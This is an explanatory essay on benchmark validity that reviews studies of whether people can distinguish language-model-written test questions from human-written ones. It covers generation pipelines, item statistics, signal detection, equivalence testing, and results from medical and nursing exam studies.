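# Can people tell model-written test questions from human-written ones, and does it matter for benchmark validity?

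## Why language models write test questions, and what makes a test valid

A benchmark is a set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a task, a metric and the phenomenon that the two together represent. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. An item is a question together with any answer options and answer key.

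People used to write most test items by hand, and many still do. In the conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% of benchmarks contained new handcrafted items and 31.2% contained items from a language model (many benchmarks mix their sources, so the figures overlap). Some builders of benchmarks with model-written items defend those items by saying that people cannot tell them from human-written ones. Whether this defence works depends on both how a question reads and what a score on it measures, which are easy to confuse.

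### The case for machine-written questions

The most obvious reason to use language models to write test questions is cost. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, BenchMaker, produces each item for half a cent in 0.38 minutes, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini as the writer. At that rate, a thousand items cost five dollars and take a little over six hours.

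More elaborate systems cost more. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports spending $48.67 on 199 finished questions about personal finance and $284.13 on 970 about machine learning, or 24 and 29 cents each. The runs took two to four days. In *FinInteract* (2026), which consists of deliberately ambiguous questions about finance, each accepted question costs 31 cents. About half of that is spent on unusable passages, since only one candidate passage in nine supports a question. These figures cover only model calls and leave out pay for the people who design the system and check its output, so comparing them with a writer's wage overstates the saving.

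Because model-written questions are cheap, they are also easy to replace. Language models train on text from the web, and a published benchmark sooner or later ends up in that text. A model may then recall an answer it was supposed to work out, which researchers call contamination. A generator can write new questions at any time from documents too recent for the tested models to have seen. *YourBench* (2025), for example, uses documents from after March 2025. The alternative is to keep the test data secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to test models on data they cannot have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

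A newly written test can still be contaminated, though, because the language model that writes it may reproduce questions from its own training data. Bean and colleagues advise builders to check for contamination even when a language model wrote the items. Developers also now train the models being tested partly on machine-written text, and Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* that this text may include rephrased benchmark questions. Checks that compare text token by token miss such copies.

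Then there are subjects for which writers are hard to find at all. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, a model wrote four questions, one at each level, from each of 12,151 source texts: textbooks, technical standards and research papers. That makes 48,604 questions. Hiring enough engineers to write them would be a different kind of project. (The source texts were all public, so the questions were new but the facts in them need not have been.)

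### From a document to an item

Pipelines for generating test questions differ in detail but follow the same basic steps, which a single question can illustrate. Suppose someone building a benchmark on pump maintenance starts with this made-up sentence from a manual: "Replace the shaft seal after 4,000 hours of running, or after 2,500 hours if the water carries sand."

The builder puts the passage into a prompt, the written instruction to the generator, and asks for a multiple-choice question with four options and a key. The question must call for a calculation and have a single correct answer that the passage supports. Some builders have no document and start with only a topic. BenchMaker, for instance, starts with a description of the ability to test, which the generator first uses to list attributes and ways to make a question harder.

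The generator then writes more candidates than the builder needs. In *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search collections of similar documents, it wrote ten candidates per sample and 48,000 in all. For the pump, three candidates might come back:

- "Which section of the manual discusses shaft seals?"
- "After how many hours should the owner replace the shaft seal?"
- "A pump draws sandy water and runs ten hours a day. After how many days is its shaft seal due for replacement?" The options are 250, 400, 625 and 1,000, and the generator has marked 400 as correct.

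A model, often the same one that wrote the candidates, now filters them. It rejects the first because the question is about the document and doesn't test knowledge of pumps. *RARE* describes this as a frequent fault in its simplest questions. The second has two defensible answers, depending on the sand. The third is a good question with a wrong answer key, because the generator divided 4,000 by ten without accounting for the sand.

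To catch a wrong key like this, BenchMaker has the generator answer its own question several times, then compares the majority answer with the key. Here the majority answer is 250 and the key is 400, so the generator is shown the reasoning for both and must choose between them. It may then pick 250, the correct answer. But if the generator makes the same mistake every time, its answers match the wrong key and the error goes undetected. Software usually also removes near-duplicates, such as a second question about a pump that runs five hours a day.

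Finally, a person reads every item or only a sample. The reviewer might notice that the pump question doesn't identify the pump. A test-taker without the manual cannot know the 2,500-hour rule, so the reviewer adds the model number, and the item goes into the benchmark.

The share of candidates that these checks reject varies widely. *IndustrialKnowEval* discarded 3,100 questions after automatic verification and 2,222 after manual review, and kept 43,282 (89%). *SkillGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, kept 187 of 678 candidate tasks (27.6%) after human inspection. These rates are weak evidence of which benchmark is better, because the quality of the final items depends on how good the candidates were as well as how strictly they were reviewed. But the rates matter for any experiment on whether people can spot machine-written questions. The judges usually see only questions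 that passed a filter, so the experiment tests the generator and the filter together.

### What validity means

Is the pump question any good? It depends whether one is asking about the question or about the test it sits in.

Item validity is a property of a single question, which is valid if it is clear, follows its specification and has a correct answer key. If six items in a set of 200 are ambiguous and four others have a wrong answer key, the remaining 190 items, or 95%, are valid.

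Benchmark validity concerns the conclusions people draw from scores on the whole set of questions. The testing profession developed this idea long before language models. The *Assessment Glossary* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity as how well theory and the evidence gathered so far support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A score may therefore support one conclusion but not another, and each conclusion needs its own evidence. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* takes the same view. AERA, APA and NCME, which represent American educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, have published it jointly since 1966, and a joint committee is now revising the 2014 edition.

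A test can go wrong by letting something it isn't meant to measure, such as reading speed, affect the scores. It can also go wrong by leaving out part of what it should measure, which NCME calls construct underrepresentation (the construct is the ability or trait in question). Suppose 180 of 200 pump items are about seals, and a model gets those right and everything else wrong. It scores 90%, but that score doesn't show that the model knows pumps, even if every item is flawless.

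AI benchmark researchers have adopted this vocabulary. Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence, including face validity, which is whether a test looks like a fair representation of its subject. Convergent and discriminant validity depend on how test scores correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another to some degree if they measure the same thing, and should correlate less with measures of other things. For example, a correlation of 0.9 between two mathematics benchmarks would be encouraging if each had a correlation of only 0.4 with a test of politeness.

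Benchmark builders often skip this work. Only 53.4% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

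A second NIST publication, *New Report* (February 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe. Anyone who replaces a human-written set with a machine-written one assumes that both come from the same universe.

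### Difficulty, discrimination and rank agreement

Some properties of an item can be measured only by giving the test. One is difficulty, the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly, so a higher figure means an easier item. If 14 of 20 models get the pump question right, its difficulty is 0.70.

Human writers are poor at estimating how difficult a question will be. GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions whose writers labelled each one for difficulty, and NIST found that these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. Language models that generate questions are no better at estimating difficulty. When Yuan and colleagues asked for language-understanding questions at set levels of difficulty, the levels had almost no correlation with how often models answered incorrectly. The correlation rose to 0.415 when they instead measured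 difficulty by how often the generator's own answers disagreed with the answer key.

Discrimination is how well an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors, measures it as the correlation between success on the item and the total score on all the other items. A correlation above 0.30 counts as good and one below 0.10 as poor. An older method, calculated by hand, compares the top and bottom scorers. If nine of the ten strongest models answer the pump question correctly and five of the ten weakest do, the index is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

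With the wrong key back in place, the strong models still work out 250 but are marked wrong. Perhaps two of the ten strongest and five of the ten weakest now get the point, for an index of −0.3. The Washington guide treats a negative value as a reason to look for this mistake. It also warns that good item statistics don't prove validity. They show that the items are consistent with one another, but consistent items can still measure the wrong thing.

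Rank agreement measures how similarly two whole benchmarks order the same models. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C. Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences in rank, is 0.8. Kendall's correlation subtracts the share of pairs that flip from the share that keep their order. Here one of the six pairs flips, so it is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

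Neither measure compares the scores themselves. If four models score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on one benchmark and 50, 40, 30 and 20 on the other, rank agreement is perfect, but a score of 50 means something different on each. The testing profession requires more before it will substitute one version of a test for another. NCME reserves the term "alternate forms" for versions that measure the same constructs in the same ways and follow the same content and statistical specifications. Even then, ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* explains that raw scores are not comparable, because one form may have harder questions. Testing companies such as ETS adjust for the difference with a statistical procedure called equating.

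### The argument from indistinguishability

With these terms in place, it is possible to set out the defence of machine-written questions properly. The builders of Auto-Arena, an automated system for ranking language models, relied on reasoning of this kind. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. People cannot tell the model-written items from human-written ones.
2. Items that people cannot tell apart do not differ in ways that matter for measurement.
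3. The human-written items are a sound measure.

Therefore the model-written items are a sound measure too.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject at least one of them. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

Origin-guessing experiments test Premise 1 by showing people items without their source and asking who or what wrote them. The results depend heavily on the design. The judges may be students, subject experts or passers-by, and they may see one item or fifty. Some experiments force a choice between "human" and "machine", while others also offer "cannot tell", so judges who are equally unsure produce different data in the two designs. A finding that "people cannot tell" is therefore a claim about particular judges, with particular information, in a sample of a particular size.

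The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which origin-guessing experiments do not test. The pump question, for example, reads the same whether its key is 250 or 400. The relevant evidence comes from methods that can detect differences readers miss. These include software that classifies text or counts its features, comparisons of difficulty and discrimination when the same students take both kinds of item, and comparisons of models' scores and rankings on both kinds of benchmark. They also include audits of answer keys and tests of whether questions favour the model that generated them.

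Builders tend to take premise 3 for granted. Evidence on it comes from reviews such as Bean and colleagues' and from counts of errors in human-written benchmarks. If the human-written set has many wrong answers in its key, or covers only a small part of its subject, a machine-written set could match it in every respect and still be a bad test.

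## Experiments that let people answer "cannot tell"

One way to test Premise 1, that people cannot tell model-written items from human-written ones, is to show people questions and ask whether a human or a machine wrote them. Allowing "cannot tell" as a third answer seems more honest than forcing a choice, because judges with no idea don't have to pretend. But the resulting numbers are easy to misread, as the experiment behind Auto-Arena shows.

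### The Auto-Arena study

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ranks language models without human labour. A language model writes questions in eight categories, including role-play, coding and mathematics. Two candidate models debate each question over three rounds, criticising each other's answers and asking follow-up questions. A committee of five other models picks the winner, and the results determine each model's rating, as in chess. The resulting ranking of 15 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

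Zhao and colleagues instructed the examiner to write questions that a user would be likely to ask in real life. To check whether it had, they mixed 30 generated mathematics questions with 30 real ones. Of the real questions, 10 came from the expert-written benchmark MT-Bench, 4 from the 2024 AMC 8 mathematics competition and 16 from college entrance exams. Two volunteers, both frequent users of language models, labelled randomly drawn questions as "AI-generated", "real-life" or "cannot tell".

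Volunteer 1 was correct on 27.1% of the questions, incorrect on 27.1% and could not tell on 45.8%. Volunteer 2 was correct on 38.9%, incorrect on 11.9% and could not tell on 49.2%. Cohen's kappa between the two volunteers was −0.11, where 0 means two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Zhao and colleagues cited the many "cannot tell" answers, the low share of correct ones and the lack of agreement, and concluded that people most likely cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, "indicating small differences".

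Volunteer 2's results don't fit that conclusion. The percentages match 59 judgments per person, which would make Volunteer 1 right 16 times and wrong 16 times, as expected from guessing. Volunteer 2 would have been right 23 times and wrong 7 times, or 77% correct excluding "cannot tell" answers. Someone guessing on 30 questions would score at least that far from 15, in either direction, about once in 190 attempts. With two volunteers, the chance that at least one would get such a result by luck is about one in a hundred. This is decent evidence that Volunteer 2 could tell some of the questions apart.

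The low kappa is consistent with this, because if Volunteer 1 was guessing, the two would agree only at chance level however good Volunteer 2 was. It is unclear what Volunteer 2 noticed. The results don't separate real questions from generated ones, so Volunteer 2 may just have recognised the style of an entrance exam.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo debate Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, on all 60 questions. GPT-4 Turbo won 80.00% of the debates on generated questions and 75.86% on real ones. Zhao and colleagues took this four-point gap as validating the generated questions, but with about 30 debates on each set, a 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −17 to +25 percentage points. The pairing was also an easy test, because almost any sensible set of questions would put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of Haiku.

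Zhao and colleagues used the same two models to test whether a model gains an advantage by writing the questions. Each wrote 30 mathematics questions, and the pair debated both sets. GPT-4 Turbo won 80.00% of debates on its own questions and 76.92% on Haiku's, while Haiku won 20.00% on GPT-4 Turbo's and 23.08% on its own. Each model therefore did about three points better on its own questions, a difference well within what chance could produce. Zhao and colleagues checked only whether the stronger model would still win on the weaker one's questions. GPT-4 Turbo would have met that standard even if its win rate had been 29 points lower on Haiku's questions than on its own. A much smaller advantage could decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

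Zhao and colleagues also read the generated questions that had definite answers and found all of them solvable. They searched the web for 100 generated questions and for samples from three older benchmarks, then compared each question with the top ten results. Exact matching of short stretches of text flagged 2% of the generated questions, against 42% for MMLU, 33% for ARC Challenge and 18% for HellaSwag. A looser measure, similarity of meaning, flagged 28% of the generated questions, against 41%, 35% and 43% for the same benchmarks. Some generated questions may therefore be lightly reworded human ones, which could help explain why they are hard to spot.

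### What a cannot-tell rate measures

Both volunteers answered "cannot tell" nearly half the time, but one performed at chance and the other did not. Signal detection theory explains how this can happen. Psychologists use it to separate how well people perceive a difference from how willing they are to report it.

Suppose we can put a number on how machine-like each question seems to the judge. Human-written questions average −0.5 and machine-written ones +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the two distributions overlap a great deal. The judge answers "machine" when the number is above 0.7, "human" when it is below −0.7, and "cannot tell" in between.

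Now take a machine-written question:

- To earn a correct answer, its impression must land at least 0.2 standard deviations above its average. The probability is 0.421.
- To earn a wrong answer, it must land at least 1.2 standard deviations below its average. The probability is 0.115.
- The judge abstains the rest of the time, with probability 0.464.

Human-written questions give the same figures by symmetry. The judge abstains on about 46% of questions, but about 79% of the answers it does give are correct (0.421 / (0.421 + 0.115)).

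For a judge who cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, impressions of both kinds average zero. If this judge abstains whenever an impression is within 0.62 of zero, the abstention rate on the same questions is again about 46%, and the remaining answers split evenly between right and wrong.

| Judge | Correct | Incorrect | Cannot tell | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge with some ability | 42.1% | 11.5% | 46.4% | 79% |
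| Volunteer 2 | 38.9% | 11.9% | 49.2% | 77% |
| Model judge with no ability | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.4% | 50% |
| Volunteer 1 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 45.8% | 50% |

The cannot-tell rate depends heavily on how cautious the judge is, even when the judge's ability stays the same. If the able judge in the example abstains only when the impression is within 0.1 of zero, the rate falls to 7%. If the same judge answers only when the impression is more than 1.5 from zero, the rate rises to 82%, and 87% of the remaining answers are correct.

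An experimenter can control how cautious participants are by penalizing wrong answers. In this example, a threshold of 0.7 means answering only when at least two-thirds sure, which is sensible if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two. The Auto-Arena appendix mentions no scoring rule, so each volunteer had to decide how sure to be before answering.

In the model, counting abstentions as errors also makes the able judge look worse than a coin flip. The judge is correct on 42% of all questions, but would get 69% right if forced to answer every one. Fifty per cent is the right comparison only when the judge answers everything. A guesser who abstained as often as Volunteer 2 would be correct on about 25% of all questions, while Volunteer 2 was correct on 38.9%. Giving half a point for each abstention, which is what a coin flip would score on average, raises Volunteer 2 to 63.5%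 and leaves Volunteer 1 at 50%.

*I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025) uses the labels "LLM-generated", "Human-generated" and "Undecided" to study how well language models detect machine text. Its instructions to the people checking the models' work count "Undecided" as correct for a bland passage about quantum mechanics, because the passage has no distinguishing features. This is a defensible way to grade a detector because it rewards calibration. But every text has an origin, even if no one can detect it, so a score that combines correct identifications with justified abstentions cannot show how often the judge identified the origin.

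### Why failing to beat chance does not show equality

Volunteer 1 got 16 of 32 answers right, which is exactly the chance rate, but the 95% interval runs from 34% to 66%. If Volunteer 1 had been the only judge, the result would have been compatible both with no ability and with getting nearly two in three answers right.

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the judge were guessing. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the judge is guessing, because a small experiment rarely produces surprising data even when the judge is somewhat better than chance. If a judge's true accuracy is 60%, a forced-choice experiment with 60 questions will fail to find a significant difference from chance about three times in four.

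Researchers still often read a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who rated on a continuous scale how human or machine-made each text seemed. Ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly, and the paper concludes that people cannot tell them apart. A confidence interval for the difference would have been much more informative, because with that many judgments it could have ruled out all but small effects. An average can also hide the fact that some people do better than others. In the same data, self-reported expertise in the subject correlated at 0.35 with accuracy.

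Showing equality requires a different test. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that an equivalence test reverses the usual starting point and assumes that a relevant difference exists. The experimenter must therefore specify beforehand how large a difference would matter, which is called the margin. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin.

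Fixing the margin first matters because anyone who sees the data first can choose one wide enough to pass. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, so accuracy between 45% and 55% counts as no meaningful ability. For accuracy near one half, a 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.25/n) in each direction, where n is the number of judgments. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 independent judgments. (For the 90% interval, the figure is 271.)

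This is a minimum, since an interval exactly as wide as the margin fits only if observed accuracy is exactly 50%, and judges with no ability will usually score a little above or below that. For such judges to have an 80% chance of passing the 90% version, the experiment needs about 860 judgments. If judges can also answer "cannot tell" and do so 46% of the time, collecting even 385 definite answers takes around 720 questions.

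The number of judgments needed also depends on whether they are independent. Ten people who judge the same question may all react to the same odd phrase, and one person who judges fifty questions brings the same habits to each. If ten people judge every question and their answers to the same question correlate at just 0.1, the experiment needs 1.9 times as many judgments as it would if the answers were independent.

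Few studies set out to meet this standard. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) tried to in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, but reported that they fell short. Before having a language model write 10,000 reviews of university courses, they tuned its instructions over three rounds. In each round, another model judged 30 real and 30 synthetic reviews in a forced choice. Between rounds, they revised the instructions to remove cues that had given the synthetic reviews away. In the last round, the judge was right 43.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. However, they did not claim equivalence, because the 95% interval ran from 31.6% to 55.9% and their ten-point margin required it to lie between 40% and 60%.

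In the last round, the judge called 56 of the 60 reviews real and identified none of the synthetic ones, so all 26 of its correct answers were for real reviews. Accuracy near one half can come from a judge who sees no difference, but also from one who gives almost the same answer every time. Elsewhere in the same appendix, a judge model (GPT-5.4) flagged 97.5% of whole synthetic reviews and only 15% of real ones. It is unclear why the two results differ so much, but the failure in the 60-review experiment didn't mean the difference was undetectable.

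Any experiment that finds no difference also needs a positive control, a comparison with a known difference that a working experiment should detect. Without one, nobody can tell whether the items were alike or the judges weren't paying attention. The result also holds only for the judges who took part. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted bugs into real programs and found that two language models had difficulty telling the resulting patches from historical ones in blinded comparisons. This result does not show whether human programmers could tell them apart.

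### Other ways to ask

An alternative is to show judges items in pairs and let them call a tie. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of search queries for scientific papers. Two annotators compared its machine-written queries with human-written ones, judging which query in each pair a person would be more likely to type into a search box, and a third settled disagreements. The machine-written queries won 12% of comparisons, lost 10% and tied 78%.

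A tie rate raises the same problem as a cannot-tell rate, since it depends on how readily the annotators call a tie. But Wei and colleagues also ran comparisons in which a difference was likely. The benchmark's queries won 88%, lost 2% and tied 10% against queries that a language model had written without human examples to imitate. Human-written queries won 82% and lost 10% against the same model-written queries. The annotators could evidently see differences and were willing to report them, which makes their 78% tie rate more informative than the abstentions in Auto-Arena. However, the percentages suggest about 50 pairs per comparison, so only about 11 of the pairs behind that tie rate weren't ties. A tie also means only that the two queries seemed equally realistic, and a judge might spot the machine-written one at once and still think a researcher could have typed it.

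A ranking works similarly. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of the prompts people give chatbots, annotators ranked three prompts shown side by side: a real one, one filled in from a template and one written by a language model. The real prompts took 39.2% of first places, the model-written ones 36.1%, and the templated ones, which served as a control, 24.7%.

Rating scales are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations*, raters scored how strongly they agreed that a model had generated each exam question. Questions by human experts averaged 3.00 and new ones from GPT-4 averaged 3.35, with standard deviations of about 0.9. An average of 3 could mean that most raters chose 3 because they had no idea, or that raters had opinions but split almost evenly between 2 and 4. Only the full distribution of ratings would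 distinguish these cases. A scale without a midpoint at least makes every rater lean one way, and confidence ratings record how strongly.

Recent experiments on test questions that offer an explicit "cannot tell" option are hard to find. Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, where they let participants skip guessing whether a human or a model wrote a question. Skipping is a poor substitute for "cannot tell", though, because participants may also skip out of boredom or hurry.

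The format also changes how hard the task is. In the signal-detection example, the able judge gets 69% right in a forced choice on single questions. The same judge gets 76% when shown one question of each kind and asked which is the machine's, because the judge can use evidence from both. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found a gap in the same direction. Their annotators did more than 20 points better with pairs of Arabic or Russian texts than with single ones. The single texts were also of a different type, so the format explains only part of the gap.

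### Who is asked, and how much they read

The best-known evidence that people cannot recognise machine text comes from people with little experience of it. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed untrained judges stories, news articles and recipes written by either people or GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The judges did no better than chance. The researchers then tried quick training with detailed instructions, annotated examples or paired examples. Accuracy rose to 55% at most, and the improvement was not significant across the three types of text.

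Four years later, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got very different results with much better generators. They hired annotators to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Without any training or feedback, five annotators who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles in the first 60 and wrongly flagged fewer than one in twenty of the human-written ones. Their majority vote misclassified only one of the 300 articles.

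Four other annotators, who either didn't use language models or used them only for things other than writing, flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and about half of the human-written ones. On the scale of the signal-detection example, where the able judge's averages were 1 apart, the experienced annotators' averages were more than 3 apart and the inexperienced annotators' about 0.1. The inexperienced annotators rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 and might rarely have used a "cannot tell" button, so neither confidence nor abstention rate is a reliable measure of ability.

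Experience is also specific to particular models. One of the five, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, wrongly flagged 30% of human-written articles in the round with Claude. Another caught at least 86% of machine-written articles in the first three rounds but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, and none after the researchers told o1-pro to disguise its style. Findings about who can tell can therefore go out of date as models change, and all of these generators are now old.

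Auto-Arena's volunteers used language models frequently, but some of Russell and colleagues' poor performers, who used them for tasks other than writing, may have done so too. The description therefore doesn't show whether the volunteers resemble the poor performers or the experienced annotators. The volunteers also had much less to read. The experienced annotators judged articles by looking for favourite words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and a request to integrate a fraction is too short to contain these clues.

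Short text is harder to classify, even for judges who do well with longer text. Wang and colleagues' 19 annotators, all researchers or practitioners who worked with language models, averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages, but the one who judged short Arabic tweets scored 50.1%. Aperstein and Apartsin tested length more directly by giving their judge model single sentences from the course reviews. Its accuracy fell from 93% on whole reviews to 60%. It flagged 37% of synthetic sentences and about 15% of real ones, so each sentence carried a weak signal, and these signals added up over a whole review.

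The same arithmetic applies to a set of questions. If the cues in different questions are independent, the separation grows with the square root of the number of questions a judge sees together. A judge who gets 55% right on single questions, at the edge of a five-point margin, could in principle get about 90% right on batches of 100 that are either all model-written or all human-written. Software can combine faint cues that well, but people are unlikely to.

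Auto-Arena's experiment showed volunteers short mathematics questions, one at a time. Mathematics is perhaps the category with the least prose. The same examiner also writes requests such as one for a marketing strategy for a sustainable fashion startup, "including social media campaigns and influencer partnerships". Such requests would give an experienced reader more clues about whether a model wrote them, but the volunteers did not see any.

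## Exam questions: who can tell, and how students perform on them

Most experiments on whether people can spot machine-written test questions come from medical and nursing schools, which use many multiple-choice questions and want help writing them. These experiments have two advantages over the Auto-Arena study. First, the judges usually write such exams or are about to take them. Second, in several experiments students both answered the questions and guessed who wrote them, which gives some evidence on premise 2, that questions people cannot tell apart do not differ in ways that matter for measurement. Nearly all the experiments that asked who wrote a question allowed only two answers, "human" or "AI".

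### Examiners and teachers who could not tell

For *ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions* (2023), Cheung, Lau and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 four-option questions from passages in two standard textbooks, and used them unedited. They did this in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Two professors wrote another 50 questions from the same passages. Five experienced clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then scored all 100 for quality and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one, without knowing how many came from each source.

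The share of correct guesses ranged from 28% to 82%, depending on the assessor and on who had written the questions. Both extremes belong to one person, Assessor B, who recognised 14 of ChatGPT's 50 questions and 41 of the professors' 50. That may look like a talent for recognising human work. But B answered "human" for 77 of the 100 questions, and anyone who does that will be right about most of the human ones. B's total was 55 out of 100, and the other four scored 47, 53, 57 and 58. (A software detector built for GPT-2, a much older model, had the same habit in a stronger form. It was right about 90% of the professors' questions and 14% of ChatGPT's.)

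No assessor's guesses correlated significantly with who had actually written the questions. Together the assessors were right 270 times out of 500, or 54%, which is about equally consistent with a slight ability to tell the questions apart and with no ability. They rated the professors' questions higher for clinical relevance, 7.88 against 7.56 out of 10, but their ratings did not differ significantly on the other four scales. Total scores for ChatGPT's questions varied more, as one would expect when nobody has removed the bad ones.

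Students had been no better at identifying machine-generated questions in an earlier experiment on university exams in machine learning. In *From Human Days to Machine Seconds* (2022), they labelled 56% of the human-written questions and 55% of the machine-generated ones "human".

In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026) also collected judgments on multiple-choice questions for graduate nursing courses. GPT-4 wrote 25 questions and nurse educators wrote 25 to the same course objectives. The researchers put all 50 into one template with identical layout and numbering, and 27 other educators rated each question on eight aspects of quality. After the ratings, the researchers asked these educators who had written each question, and they were right 51.4% of the time.

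Asking educators who wrote the questions only at the end keeps suspicions about AI out of the quality ratings. It also means that they first read the questions with other things in mind, and people who knew from the start that they were looking for ChatGPT's work might have done better. If the roughly 1,350 guesses were independent, a 90% interval for accuracy would run from 49% to 54%, within five points of 50%. But 27 people judged the same 50 questions, and if their answers to the same question correlate at just 0.1, the interval widens to between 47% and 56%, slightly outside that margin.

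In the experiment, GPT-4's questions also went through repeated prompting and expert refinement, while educators checked each of their own questions only once. Alnomasy and colleagues suggest that the extra refinement may explain why GPT-4's questions were rated slightly higher for cognitive level, realism of the scenario and fit with the course.

The nurse educators may have failed because the questions weren't about their own courses. *Toward Realistic AI-Generated Student Questions to Support Instructor Training*, presented by Cardia, Pentangelo and colleagues at EC-TEL 2025, a European conference on educational technology, tested instructors on questions about their own lectures. The researchers recorded short lectures by seven computer science instructors and collected questions about them from 121 students. GPT-4o then wrote questions from the transcripts while playing simulated students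 with varying levels of knowledge, motivation and other traits. Each instructor saw equal numbers of real and simulated questions, along with the moment in the lecture when each one arose. Their accuracy in telling the two apart was close to chance.

However, these were questions a student might ask a teacher, not exam items. They had no answer options or key, and the instructors had no collection of earlier questions to compare them with. The prompt also included real students' questions as examples to imitate.

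Results near chance are typical of the wider literature. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent experiments in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text had a 95% interval entirely above 50%. But Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of judges rather than the number of judgments, which makes them very wide for small panels. With seven judges, as in the EC-TEL study, even 85% accuracy would have given an interval that included 50%.

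### Judges who could tell

The clearest exception comes from the Banking Academy of Vietnam. In *A ChatGPT-Based Approach for Questions Generation in Higher Education*, Vu, Truong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 390 questions for a corporate finance course, and threw out 74 that were duplicates or lacked information needed to solve them. They mixed some of the rest with questions from the academy's workbook, then surveyed 91 people, asking whether a human or ChatGPT had written each of 15 questions.

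Guessing would get an average of 7.5 out of 15 right. Lecturers averaged 13.5, students who had finished the course 8.1, those still taking it 7.0, and those who had never taken it 6.7. The text doesn't give the number of lecturers, and the average could come from just two people. Even then, the chance of two people getting at least 27 out of 30 right by guessing is only about four in a million.

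Medical students at Saarland University in Germany also beat chance, in an exam that counted towards their grade. For *Can students identify AI?*, Vogt, Wolf and colleagues (2026) mixed 30 questions by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 30 from the national licensing exam. After each standalone question or case that developed over several questions, 119 fifth-year students said which source it came from. They were right 63.9% of the time (95% interval 58.6% to 69.2%). The abstract reports that recognition "did not differ" between the AI and licensing questions, meaning that students were about equally good at recognising both.

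Laupichler, Rother and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models in Medical Education*, found a smaller effect at the University of Bonn. They gave 161 students a practice exam in neurophysiology, with 25 questions written by an experienced lecturer and 25 by GPT-3.5. Students identified the source correctly 57% of the time (95% interval 55.4% to 58.6%). With so many judgments, this is far beyond chance, but it is of little use for telling who wrote a particular question. On the scale of the signal-detection example, 57% corresponds to a separation of about 0.35 and Saarland's 64% to about 0.7, compared with 1 for the able judge.

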